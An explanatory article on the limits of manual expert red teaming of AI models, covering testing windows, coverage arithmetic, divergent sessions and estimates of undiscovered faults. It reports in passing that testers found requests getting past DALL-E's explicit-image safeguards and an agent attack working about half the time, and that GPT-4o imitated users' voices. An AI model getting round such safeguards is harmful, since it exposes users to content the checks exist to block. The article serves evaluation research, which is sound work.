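# Limits of manual expert red teaming: time, coverage and reproducibility

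## What is manual expert red teaming?

In manual expert red teaming, people with specialist knowledge, such as experts in infectious disease or election law, test an AI model by conversing with it and trying to draw out harmful or otherwise unwanted behaviour. They write the prompts and judge the replies themselves. The name comes from security work, where a "red team" plays the adversary to show the defenders their weaknesses. Developers use the method mainly before a release, while they still have time to retrain the model, add a safeguard or rewrite the rules on its use.

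The term "AI red teaming" covers much more than manual expert red teaming, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the field has no consensus on its scope or structure. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which only 38 are manual. Some set no requirements for who takes part, some use crowdworkers, and some call for licensed professionals or security practitioners.

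Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started red teaming with crowdworkers in mid-2022. According to Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024), the company asked them to use their own judgement about what to attack and gave them no specific threat to look for. In 2023, a public event called the Generative Red Teaming Challenge brought in thousands of participants, many without a technical background. People can recognise an insulting reply with ordinary judgement, but they need expertise to recognise a laboratory protocol that would actually work. Developers therefore also pay a small number of experts who can tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds dangerous.

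In automated red teaming, a program writes the prompts, and often a program grades the replies too. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained a language model to attack its other models, a job usually done by a team of human testers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that every model receives in the same form. Red teamers can change course once they see how a particular model answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts this freedom as a key advantage over benchmarks, but the same freedom also causes much of the trouble with manual red teaming.

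### One campaign from start to finish

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, November 2024) is a detailed public account of how a developer organises such testing. It uses "campaign" to mean one scoped effort to test a particular model, system or area of concern, and breaks each campaign into four steps.

The campaign begins when OpenAI's own staff draw up an initial list of risk areas, because they have seen the early test results and know where they expect the model to have improved. For GPT-4, released in 2023, they gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous or power-seeking behaviour. For the image generator DALL-E 3, they were more concerned with misleading pictures and bias. The company then recruits outside experts based on the chosen areas, and those experts can widen or refine the list after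 they join.

Next the company decides which version of the model to give the testers. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but it may be clumsy to use and reveals little about the final product. A later version with safeguards lets testers probe those safeguards. Only the released product shows exactly what users encounter, but they are already using it by the time it is tested.

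The third step is to give the testers an interface, instructions and a format for their notes. The interface may be the ordinary chat product, direct access for the tester's own programs, or a special platform that shows several replies side by side. Instructions can be loose ("explore as you choose") or specify the threats to test and how to present results. Feffer and colleagues found time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks, but that range includes automated methods, so it is a poor guide to how long experts typically get.

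Then the experts test the model and write up what they find. In OpenAI's format, a write-up commonly includes the prompt and reply or the whole conversation, a category, a risk level (such as low, medium or high) and a note on how the tester chose that level. In the fourth step, the company's staff check whether an existing policy covers each example and whether the reply breaks that policy. Where no policy applies, they write a new one or change what they want the model to do. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. The company may also turn the experts' prompts into automated tests for later models.

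Anthropic calls its three-stage version of the process Policy Vulnerability Testing, and its *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (June 2024) follows one case through all three stages. In the planning stage, the company and its outside partners chose a policy area, election administration, which means the mechanics of registering and voting. In the testing stage, the experts asked the model questions that any voter might ask, such as which forms of identification Ohio accepts at the polls and how a resident of Cape Town registers for a South African election. Testers generally try each prompt several times and move from innocent questions to adversarial ones. The experts checked the replies for accuracy and bias, wrote down the correct or preferred answer, and noted whether any safeguard had been triggered.

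They found that an earlier version of Claude sometimes gave wrong or outdated information about registration and voting requirements. The model had no internet access, so its answers could not reflect recent changes. In the review stage, Anthropic and its partners discussed the findings and agreed on about ten remedies, such as having the model state its knowledge cutoff date and direct people to an authoritative source.

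In this case, the model gave an ordinary-looking but wrong answer to an ordinary question, and it took someone who knew election rules to see the error. Nobody had to trick the model, as testers do in the popular picture of red teaming.

### The anatomy of a conversation

As a harmless, invented example, suppose a tester opens a longer conversation with the Ohio question. This opening prompt is called the *seed*. The model replies with a list of documents. The tester could then ask whether an expired driving licence still counts, mention that she moved house last month, repeat the question in Spanish, or explain that a poll worker has just turned her away and the polls close in an hour. Each choice leads to a different conversation. The path from the seed to the point where the tester stops is called a *thread*. If the model handles the expired licence well but the change of address badly,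 the tester will discover the problem only if she mentions the move.

A *session* is one tester's single sitting with the model, and it may include several threads. The *window* is the fixed period when testers have access to the model, and any path they don't try in that period goes untested.

Testing questions about voter identification in Ohio covers only one topic in one state. A red-teaming campaign on election administration also has to account for registration deadlines, postal votes, partisan slant, first-time voters, people without a fixed address, several languages, and conversations that begin on another subject. All these combinations of harm, user, language, context and conversational path make up the *risk space*, and *coverage* is the share of it that testing has reached. Nobody can list the whole risk space, because the paths depend on what the model replies, so people can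 reason about coverage but can seldom measure it directly.

When the model gives our tester an outdated deadline and she saves the transcript with her comment, she has a *finding*. A campaign or test has a *null result* if nobody observes any unwanted behaviour.

### One example or a rate?

OpenAI hired outside experts to red team its systems for four reasons. First, it wanted to discover new risks. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice, which nobody had intended. Second, it wanted to stress-test mitigations. Testers found a class of requests that got past DALL-E's defences against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before deploying the system. Third, it wanted domain expertise that it lacked. For example, scientists examined how well the o1 models could develop protocols for biological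 experiments. Finally, it wanted an independent assessment, since people outside the company have, or at least appear to have, less of a stake in a favourable verdict. Ahmad and colleagues mention both real and perceived conflicts of interest.

Discovering that a behaviour is possible takes only one good example. For the voice imitation, one clear recording was enough, and engineers could start work on it the same day.

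Measurement estimates the *elicitation rate*, the probability *p* that a given procedure draws out the unwanted behaviour in one trial. Somebody has to fix the procedure, run it *n* times, have a *judge* (a person or a program) apply the same standard to every reply, and count the *k* trials in which the behaviour appeared. The estimate is then *k*/*n*. A single transcript of the behaviour establishes that *k* is at least 1 and, if the judge was right, that *p* is greater than zero, but little else. The model could mislead one voter in two or one in ten thousand. A developer may want to fix the fault in either case, but the public would be right to care about the difference.

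The common elements of OpenAI's write-ups, listed above, do not include the number of failed attempts, so the total number of attempts is unknown. This omission is sensible if the purpose is to give engineers something to fix, but it becomes a problem when readers treat a collection of findings as a measurement. The temptation to do so has grown because red teaming, which traditionally produced qualitative information, increasingly produces numbers, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The number is often an attack success rate, which is the fraction of attempts that a judge counts as successful.

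Experts can measure how often an attack succeeds if they set out to. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how specialists at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, tested a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. They found two new vulnerabilities and used them to build an attack that worked about half the time. That success rate applies only to that attack and doesn't show how many other vulnerabilities the product had.

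### Who uses it in 2026, and who requires it

The process documents from OpenAI and Anthropic are old by this field's standards, and practice has changed since. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls red teaming a pillar of risk assessment and describes the state of the art as a mix of automated and manual attacks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes external organisations that choose their own methods, from qualitative red teaming to automated tests, and that commit very different amounts of time.

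Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing. The article does not mention experts or human testers. One way to comply is to follow the voluntary Code of Practice that the European Commission released in July 2025. According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the final version of the code kept a requirement for independent external evaluation despite earlier talk of removing it.

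Most other red teaming is done under commitments and agreements. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. Many of the frameworks that developers have since published include red teaming, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with the US centre and the UK AI Security Institute, under which government experts have tested its safeguards against biological misuse.

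In November 2026 OpenAI named four organisations that will assess its work from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links the move to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The assessors will also examine training data and monitoring systems, so their task is much broader than talking to a model. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees.

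### Structural limits

Von Arx is complaining about arrangements that a company could change quickly, as are people who complain about a short deadline, vague instructions or a team that speaks only English. A *structural limit*, by contrast, follows from the design of the method and remains when skilled testers do everything right. Three limits may be structural.

Experts get through few conversations, because a person has to write every prompt and read every reply. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that the time and resources its expert testing consumes restrict the breadth of issues it can test. More money helps, but twice as many conversations would still be few. Coverage is also uneven. Experts explore where their knowledge leads them, as the developer hired them to do, so some risks get much of the effort and others get none. Findings are also hard to repeat or compare, because testers adapt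 each prompt to the last reply. This leaves a record of one conversation rather than a procedure that another team can simply run on the next model.

These three limits may not be equally built into the method. A developer could get somewhat better coverage by recruiting more widely, and much better records by asking testers to log every attempt. The small number of threads looks harder to fix, because people do the testing by hand.

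## How much can experts explore in a fixed window?

The number of conversations that experts finish depends on how long they have access to the model and how long each conversation takes. Public documents sometimes state the length of access but rarely the length of a conversation, so readers can only estimate the total by assuming a plausible pace.

### How long the windows are

Feffer and colleagues found time limits ranging from thirty minutes, for Anthropic's crowdworkers, to two weeks, for a 2026 exercise with domain experts. The review sorts only nine of its 38 works on manual red teaming by duration: two lasted under an hour, four took hours or days, and three took weeks. In one of the nine, cybersecurity professionals received $2,000 for ten hours' work, but they were competing against an AI agent to attack computer systems, not testing a chat model.

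For the large commercial models, better figures come from system cards (the technical documents that developers publish with a model) and from the reports of outside testers. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the ones that state a duration. An AI model did much of the compiling and the blogger made spot checks, with a warning to consult the originals. Entries for 2025 and 2026 include these:

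| Model | Released | Outside tester | Stated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks (two accounts) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | one week, with at least 2–3 days of red teaming |
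| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR is a research group that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and SecureBio works on biosecurity. Many developers disclose no duration, so the table may not be typical. It probably also overstates the time available for expert conversation, because much of the work it lists is set tasks. Only the US centre's entry separates out the red teaming, which took at least two or three days of a one-week window.

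Three press reports describe testing windows getting shorter, but all three rely on the same Financial Times article from April 2025, so they don't confirm one another. According to the wire summary *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people who said OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers "just days" for evaluations. TechBriefly (2025) reports that GPT-4's testers had six months and discovered some concerning capabilities only after two months. The Decoder contrasts those six months with the days available for o3. METR had two or three weeks with o3, which suggests that at least one outside group got more than a few days.

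Fifteen months later, testers were making the same complaint. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some had days to study a model where they used to have weeks. Researchers often shared a single access point with other testers, with a cap on requests. The cap restricts automated tests most, because a person typing prompts makes few requests, but other testers may still have used up the shared allowance.

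The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), comes closest to setting a minimum period. Under the code, evaluation teams should have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and independent outside evaluators should have adequate time on the same terms. The code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. Because this is only an example, a shorter period isn't automatically a breach. The 20 days cover preparation and analysis as well as testing.

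Every period in the table is shorter than twenty working days. GPT-5 comes closest. METR received the model four weeks before release, but the evaluation took only three weeks.

### Counting the threads

Suppose an expert has a week or two to test the Ohio voter seed. After every reply, the tester has three worthwhile ways to continue, such as mentioning the expired licence, mentioning the house move or switching to Spanish. If each thread runs for eight turns, the seed has 3⁸ = 6,561 threads. These numbers are only illustrative, since real conversations don't offer a fixed number of options.

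If a thread takes half an hour, the tester has just under four minutes per turn to read the reply, judge it and write the next prompt. In 40 hours she finishes 80 threads. Ten experts finish 800, which is about 12% of the total if none are repeated. If they picked paths independently and at random, they would reach about 753 different threads. The real overlap is probably larger, because people with the same training tend to think of the same questions.

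In general, with *b* continuations per turn, *d* turns per thread, *t* hours per turn and *H* hours of testing in total, the experts finish *H*/(*td*) threads out of *b*ᵈ. The share they cover is therefore

*H* / (*t* × *d* × *b*ᵈ).

The hours are on top of the fraction and the depth is in the exponent below it. For ten experts with 40 hours each, working at the same pace per turn, the results are as follows:

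| Turns per thread | Threads from one seed | Threads ten experts can finish | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 | 1,600 | all |
| 6 | 729 | 1,066 | all |
| 8 | 6,561 | 800 | 12% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 640 | 1.1% |
| 12 | 531,441 | 533 | 0.1% |

So a team can exhaust short conversations, at least under these assumptions. Its coverage collapses somewhere between six turns and ten.

This arithmetic assumes that the tester starts every conversation from the beginning, but some interfaces let her return to an earlier turn and continue differently from there. She then has to go through each shared opening only once, so the eight-turn tree takes 9,840 exchanges instead of 52,488, and the ten experts get through about 65% of them in their 40 hours. A developer could easily provide this big improvement, but two more turns per conversation cancel it. With ten-turn conversations, the same team completes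 only about 7% of the exchanges.

Testers also spend only part of their working week conversing with models. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 practitioners in China. One described a day that begins with reading about new technology and possible threats. He then meets colleagues to design test plans and sets up the testing environment. After the simulated attack, he analyses the results, writes a report and sends suggestions to other departments.

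If work of this kind takes half the week, the Ohio tester finishes 40 threads instead of 80. If she also spends fifteen minutes per thread writing notes and grading replies, she finishes 26. Ten experts working this way cover about 4% of the eight-turn tree. A developer could save some of that time by asking for less documentation, but it would then have findings its engineers couldn't interpret.

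### Depth or breadth?

So far the experts have had only one seed. A campaign on election administration needs many, and each thread used on one seed leaves one fewer for the others.

*Red-teaming*, an essay by a practitioner, illustrates the choice between depth and breadth with an example from cybersecurity. Testers could spend a whole exercise on whether a model helps with an "open redirect", in which a link to a trusted website sends the visitor somewhere else. They would understand that scenario thoroughly but not know whether the model would help build a phishing site. They could instead try many kinds of attack and examine none closely. The author thinks the trade-off is unavoidable for now because the ratio of effort to impact is "largely 1:1", and hopes for better tools that would change that ratio.

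Whether a broad or deep campaign is better depends partly on how rare the fault is. Suppose the ten experts can spend all 800 threads on one seed or ten threads on each of 80 seeds, choosing threads at random. A fault that appears in one thread out of ten has about a 65% chance of turning up in ten threads, so the broad campaign will catch most such faults, whichever of the 80 topics they belong to. A fault that appears in one thread out of a thousand has about a 1% chance of turning up in ten threads and about a 55% chance in 800. Only the deep campaign has a reasonable chance of finding it, and only if the experts picked the right topic.

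A developer may reasonably want depth when testing for a severe harm, such as usable help with a weapon, because even a rare failure matters. Breadth looks more sensible for wrong voting information, because voters in Ohio and Cape Town need different facts, and a common error affects more people than one that takes eight specific conversational turns to reach.

A short deadline can leave testers with neither breadth nor depth. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six red-teaming exercises and found that some crowdworkers with a time limit kept returning to the same risk area because harmful replies came easily there. The expert teams had fewer time restrictions and explored risks in more detail. However, all six exercises tested models from 2023 or earlier, and some expert teams have since had to work in a week or less.

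Managers can divide topics among testers to avoid duplicating work. Ren and colleagues interviewed a member of a four-person team at a large social media platform, where each person monitored a separate set of keywords. He said the team's discussions stayed within the assigned keywords and had no broader goal. Under this arrangement, nobody is responsible for what lies outside the lists. Feffer and colleagues found in simulations with automated attackers that the wording of the instructions can also matter.

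Limited time restricts how much of a system experts test, as well as which topics they cover. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described the weaknesses of red teaming based on a workshop of researchers, officials and company staff. Most exercises examine a model in isolation, which CSET considers understandable given testers' limited time and capacity. But an app built on the model may also exchange data with a search engine or a weather service, and testing the model alone won't reveal faults in how they interact. Including those services would give testers even more possibilities to explore.

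### Don't experts know where to look?

The share of threads an expert covers could badly understate how much of the risk she has reached, because she doesn't explore a conversation at random. If the model answers the question about the expired licence correctly and confidently, she drops that line and presses on the change of address, where the reply sounded vague. She also recognises that many threads are the same test in different words. Twelve per cent of the threads might contain every fault the seed can produce.

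Good judgement about which threads to pursue helps far more here than extra staff. If an expert can discard one of the three continuations at each of the eight turns, 2⁸ = 256 threads remain, and ten experts can finish them all in under two working days. The full tree would occupy 82 experts for a week.

Her judgement has to be extremely good, though, because she uses it at every turn. Suppose that only one thread leads to the fault, and that at each turn she has a 90% chance of keeping the continuation that leads there. After eight turns, the chance that this thread is still among the 256 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so she is more likely than not to have discarded it. She would have no way of knowing this, because she never saw where the thread led. If her chance of keeping the right continuation is 99% at each turn, the chance that the thread survives all eight turns is about 92%.

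Experts can perhaps be right 99% of the time about familiar faults. A tester who has watched several models mishandle a change of address will keep testing the subject after one good answer. This takes knowledge of models as well as of the subject. An election lawyer can recognise a wrong answer about postal votes, but she can't tell from her legal training which turn in a conversation will make the model give it. She learns that by testing models, and her experience is least useful for behaviour that earlier models never showed.

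Testers found GPT-4o imitating users' voices, so experts can come across behavior that nobody expected. But it is hard to see how past experience could have helped them choose which conversations to continue until it appeared. This limit of experience matters because developers hire experts partly to discover new risks.

The assumption of three continuations is also generous to the experts. A tester can type almost anything into a chat window, so narrowing her choices to three sensible options means rejecting nearly everything else. The calculation assumes she does this without making a mistake.

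### Would longer access solve the problem?

Developers decide how long the window is, and OpenAI reportedly once allowed six months, for GPT-4. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give outsiders access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. He believes this dependence leads to short windows.

A better schedule would solve some of these problems. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch. It decided not to give a formal assessment because the necessary experiments would have taken significant time to develop, according to the system card quoted by miclchen. A few more weeks might well have been enough. Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn, wants outside testing to happen during training because, he argues, a capable model with bad aims could already do harm at that stage.

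Embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer's organisation, could nearly eliminate the fixed window. In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI has since named its four assessors.

Suppose ten embedded experts spent a full working year (48 weeks of 40 hours) conversing with one model, starting every thread from the same opening question about voter identification in Ohio. At the pace assumed above, they could go through the eight-turn tree almost six times, but they would cover only about half of the ten-turn tree and about 5% of the twelve-turn tree.

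Testing hours grow in proportion to the number of people and weeks, while the number of threads triples with each turn. Going from three working days to the twenty in the EU code provides nearly seven times as many hours, but that is enough for fewer than two extra turns at the same coverage. At $200 an hour, the rate paid to the cybersecurity professionals, a complete search of the eight-turn tree would cost about $656,000. Adding a ninth turn would raise the cost to about $2.2 million.

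Another drawback of long access is that the model may change in the meantime. Red teamers for GPT-4o had access from early March to late June 2024, past the launch in May, but they worked with a series of versions at different stages of training. A tester who found no fault in March couldn't assume the version released in May had none. CSET points out that an exercise captures a model at one moment and that developers have to repeat the testing to follow changes. Several months with a changing model may therefore be closer to several short windows than to one long one.

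For embedded evaluators, better information may matter more than extra time. An outsider who can only chat with the model has to infer its weak points from its replies. Someone who can also see relevant training data, earlier test results and the developer's standing instructions to the model can better judge which branches to drop and which to keep. In the example above, improving each decision from 90% to 99% more than doubled the chance of keeping the faulty thread, with no extra testing time. The EU code already asks developers to give evaluation teams such information where appropriate. It is less certain that OpenAI's assessors will have enough of it, given Von Arx's complaint that their access is very narrow.

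## Why do sessions from the same seed end in different places?

Two experts who ask the same model the same question about Ohio voter identification will usually end up discussing different things. The model's replies vary between sessions, and each expert chooses her own follow-up prompts in response.

A language model writes its reply one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore produce a list of documents that ends with a remark about provisional ballots in one session and an offer to find the polling station in another. The tester's next prompt responds to that ending, and the model computes its second reply from the whole conversation so far. A stray sentence in the first reply can thus change both the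 second prompt and the second reply, and by the sixth turn the two sessions may share only the opening question. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that because later turns depend on the conversation history, a model can show patterns of behaviour that fixed test questions fail to capture.

### One question, two sessions

As an invented example, suppose an election lawyer and a former poll worker both open with the Ohio question.

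The lawyer gets the reply that mentions provisional ballots, which officials set aside until they have checked the voter's eligibility. She asks how long a voter has to come back with a missing document. The model gives a number of days, and she asks whether weekends count. A few turns later the model gives an outdated deadline, which she catches and writes up.

The poll worker gets the model's offer to find his polling station. He accepts and mentions that he moved last month, which leads to a question about whether he stayed in the same county. He says he didn't, and the conversation turns to registration. The model's answers are all correct, so he ends the session with nothing to report.

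Neither the lawyer nor the poll worker asked about an expired licence, wrote in Spanish, or played a voter whom officials had turned away an hour before closing. They also didn't ask what happens to the provisional ballot of someone who has just moved from another county, a question that combines their two topics. The lawyer had no reason to mention a move, and provisional ballots never came up in the model's replies to the poll worker.

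Part of the difference comes from the model's randomness, and the rest comes from the testers. The poll worker, for example, had handled hundreds of provisional ballots and might well have ignored the remark about them. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets, and found that disciplinary background shapes whether people treat the work as exploration or as classification. An explorer would probably follow up an odd remark, while someone with a list of categories to fill might note it and move on.

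Some made-up numbers show how the two sources combine. Suppose that, after identical conversations, two replies agree in substance 80% of the time, and that two testers who read the same reply choose the same continuation 70% of the time. The sessions then stay together through one round with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and through eight rounds with probability 0.56⁸, or about 1%. If a developer removed the model's randomness, the sessions would still stay together through eight rounds only about 6% of the time (0.7⁸). If the testers instead followed a common script and the model stayed random, the figure would be about 17% (0.8⁸). Most sessions would still diverge with either remedy alone, and a script would also take away the freedom that makes experts worth hiring.

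Sessions that diverge can still reveal the same fault. For example, a model that gives an outdated deadline in one conversation may repeat it in others that have little else in common. Divergence matters most for faults that appear in only a few of the possible conversations.

### How many sessions does a rare branch need?

Let *p* be the share of sessions that reach a particular branch. One session misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent sessions all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one session reaches the branch is therefore

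1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 2% of sessions reach a branch, a team that runs 20 sessions has about a 33% chance of reaching it at least once. Raising that chance to 95% takes 149 sessions, nearly a fifth of the 800 eight-turn threads that ten experts could finish in a week on the earlier assumptions. Those sessions also search the seed's other branches, but they cover only one seed.

A tester who reaches a branch may still miss the fault, because the model samples its reply there too. If it gives the wrong answer on half of the visits, only 1% of sessions show the fault, and the chance that at least one of the 20 sessions shows it is about 18%.

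This formula depends heavily on the sessions being independent. Suppose that one team in ten has the experience to think of a certain branch and reaches it in 20% of its sessions, while the other nine teams never think of it. The average over all teams is still 2%, but a team picked at random has about a 90% chance of missing the branch, whether it runs 20 sessions or 149. More sessions with the same people barely help, so a developer would do better to hire somebody with a different background.

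Team members also coordinate, which is another reason their sessions are not independent. One red teamer told Ren and colleagues that "one person may attack A, while I focus on B". The second person's sessions then do not increase the chance of covering topic A.

### Estimating what two teams both missed

The formula needs *p*, which is unknown for a branch nobody has found. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. If 40% of the second catch is marked, the first catch was presumably about 40% of all the fish.

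A developer could do the same with two teams that test one model separately. Say the first team finds 12 problems, the second finds 10, and 4 appear on both lists. The first team found 4 of the second team's 10 problems, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the problems there are, the total is 12 / 0.4 = 30. Ecologists call this the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

total = (first team's findings × second team's findings) / shared findings = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30.

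Together the teams saw 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different problems, so the estimate implies that 12 remain unseen.

With counts this small, a single shared finding changes the estimated total a lot. Five shared findings would give a total of 24, and three would give 40. Somebody also has to decide which findings match, and the estimate of what remains depends directly on that judgement. For example, if one team reports a wrong deadline for provisional ballots and the other reports bad advice to a voter who forgot her licence, the two reports may describe the same problem or different ones.

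The method also assumes that every problem is equally easy to find, which is almost certainly false for AI models. Suppose any competent tester would notice the four shared problems in the first ten minutes. Without them, the first team has eight harder problems, the second has six, and the lists have no overlap, so the formula divides by zero. Two teams could easily share no harder problems if there were 50, and would be even more likely to share none if there were 500. The estimate of 30 relied entirely on overlap among the easy problems, so it could be far too low.

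Epidemiologists face this bias when they estimate the number of disease cases from overlapping records. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes hospital practitioners who code a diagnosis and often also notify the other registers. This makes a case in one source more likely to appear in another, so the estimated total is too low. Negative dependence makes the estimate too high. Two red teamers who split the topics between them will share few findings however thorough they are, so the formula will give a high estimate of unseen problems even if they have found nearly everything. The review recommends at least three sources because nobody can assess the dependence between two without a third to compare them with, and a developer would likewise need a third team.

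### Problems that appear only once

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, answers a different question. It estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen, which is

*s* / *n*,

where *n* is the number of observations and *s* is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once.

In a hypothetical log of 200 sessions, the model makes no mistake in 140, and each of the other 60 shows one problem. Most of these problems recur, but ten appear in only one session each. The estimated chance that the next session will show a new problem is therefore 10/200, or 5%. This is the chance that a session picked at random from the log would have shown a new problem if it had come last, because only ten of the 200 show a problem that appears in no other session.

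Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose this estimate for deciding when to release software. They argue that it overestimates the risk, since some problems seen once are common ones that the testers happened not to meet again. This holds on average, but a developer has only one log. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 user reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true probability 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true probability in only 53% of samples. It is therefore an unreliable upper limit when there are few sessions.

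They also stress that what the estimate means depends on who does the sampling. With reports from ordinary users, it estimates the share of users who will meet an unknown bug, whereas with random inputs from a program, it estimates only how often that program will find something new. By the same reasoning, a log of expert sessions can be used to estimate the chance that another session by similar experts will reveal a new problem. An ordinary voter asks different questions, so her chance of finding a new problem could be higher or lower.

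Easy problems also lower the estimated chance that the next session will reveal a new problem, because testers keep finding the same blunders and repeats fill the log. The low estimate may be correct even when many problems, some of them possibly severe, remain undiscovered. If 100 undiscovered problems each turn up once in 10,000 sessions, the next session has only about a 1% chance of showing any of them. But after release, a million conversations of the same kind would bring up each problem about a hundred times.

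*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to AI models. A developer who checks an ordinary statistical bound after every session, and stops as soon as it looks good, will stop too early more often than the stated error rate allows. The paper's method produces an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it. The method was tested on records of real users' sessions with coding agents, in which an AI judge and a clustering program had sorted the failures into 538 categories. On average, it needed 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%, partly because the true chance started at about 15% and fell slowly. Still, ten experts running 800 threads a week between them would need almost a month to reach even this undemanding target.

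The guarantee wouldn't apply to the experts' sessions anyway. In its basic version, the test tasks must be drawn independently from the tasks that users will bring. A tester may favour some tasks over others, but only if she knows how much more or less likely she made each task than it is in real use. An expert who follows a hunch about provisional ballots can't say how likely she was to follow it. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the bound doesn't account for how much harm a failure does, and that it depends on what counts as a new failure. The chance of a new failure never falls if every wrong answer counts as its own kind, but it drops to zero after the first example if "wrong voting information" is a single kind.

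Another correction accounts for branches that testers have visited only briefly. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing idea to situations with less than a minimum amount of data, not just those with none. This suits red teaming because one correct answer from a model that samples its replies is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

### What happens when several people test the same thing?

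No published study appears to have given several AI red-teaming experts the same seed and model under controlled conditions and then compared where they ended up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the make-up of the team, its instructions and the number of attack rounds can significantly influence the results, including which risks the team covers. But these are differences between exercises, and the best evidence on how far sessions diverge when only the tester changes comes from neighbouring fields.

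The closest comparison is the contest described earlier between cybersecurity professionals and an AI agent. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, gave ten professionals the same instructions and the same target, a university network of about 8,000 machines. Each found between 3 and 13 valid vulnerabilities, and the group found 49 different ones, so even the most productive participants found only about 27% of the total. Two of the vulnerabilities were found by most participants, but most of the others were found by only one or two people, a pattern that makes the Lincoln–Petersen estimate unreliable.

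A computer network doesn't sample its replies as a language model does, so most of the variation probably came from the people. Lin and colleagues attribute it to diverse approaches and the size of the target. Repairs may also have contributed. The researchers worked with the university's IT staff to fix the vulnerabilities that participants reported, and any fix made before the others had finished would have reduced the overlap.

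Usability research has isolated the human part of this variation more cleanly. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998), four evaluators watched the same four videotaped sessions of people using a product. The evaluators couldn't influence the tapes, so the sessions couldn't branch, but they still reported different problems. Of the 93 problems, all four evaluators detected only 20%, and 46% were each detected by only one evaluator. When each evaluator chose the ten most severe problems, no problem appeared on all four lists.

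Researchers call this variation the *evaluator effect*. *The evaluator effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2003) reviewed eleven studies and found that the average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. The effect held for both novice and experienced evaluators, and for both cosmetic and severe problems. Hertzum and Jacobsen attributed it to vague goals, vague procedures and vague criteria for what counts as a problem. They concluded that because the effect can't be eliminated completely, the simplest way to cope with it is to use several evaluators.

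*What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014) later reported a similar result with 19 experienced professionals. In one group of nine, each person reported on average 33% of all the problems the group reported. Agreement was higher on problems that at least one of them considered critical or serious, where the average was 50%.

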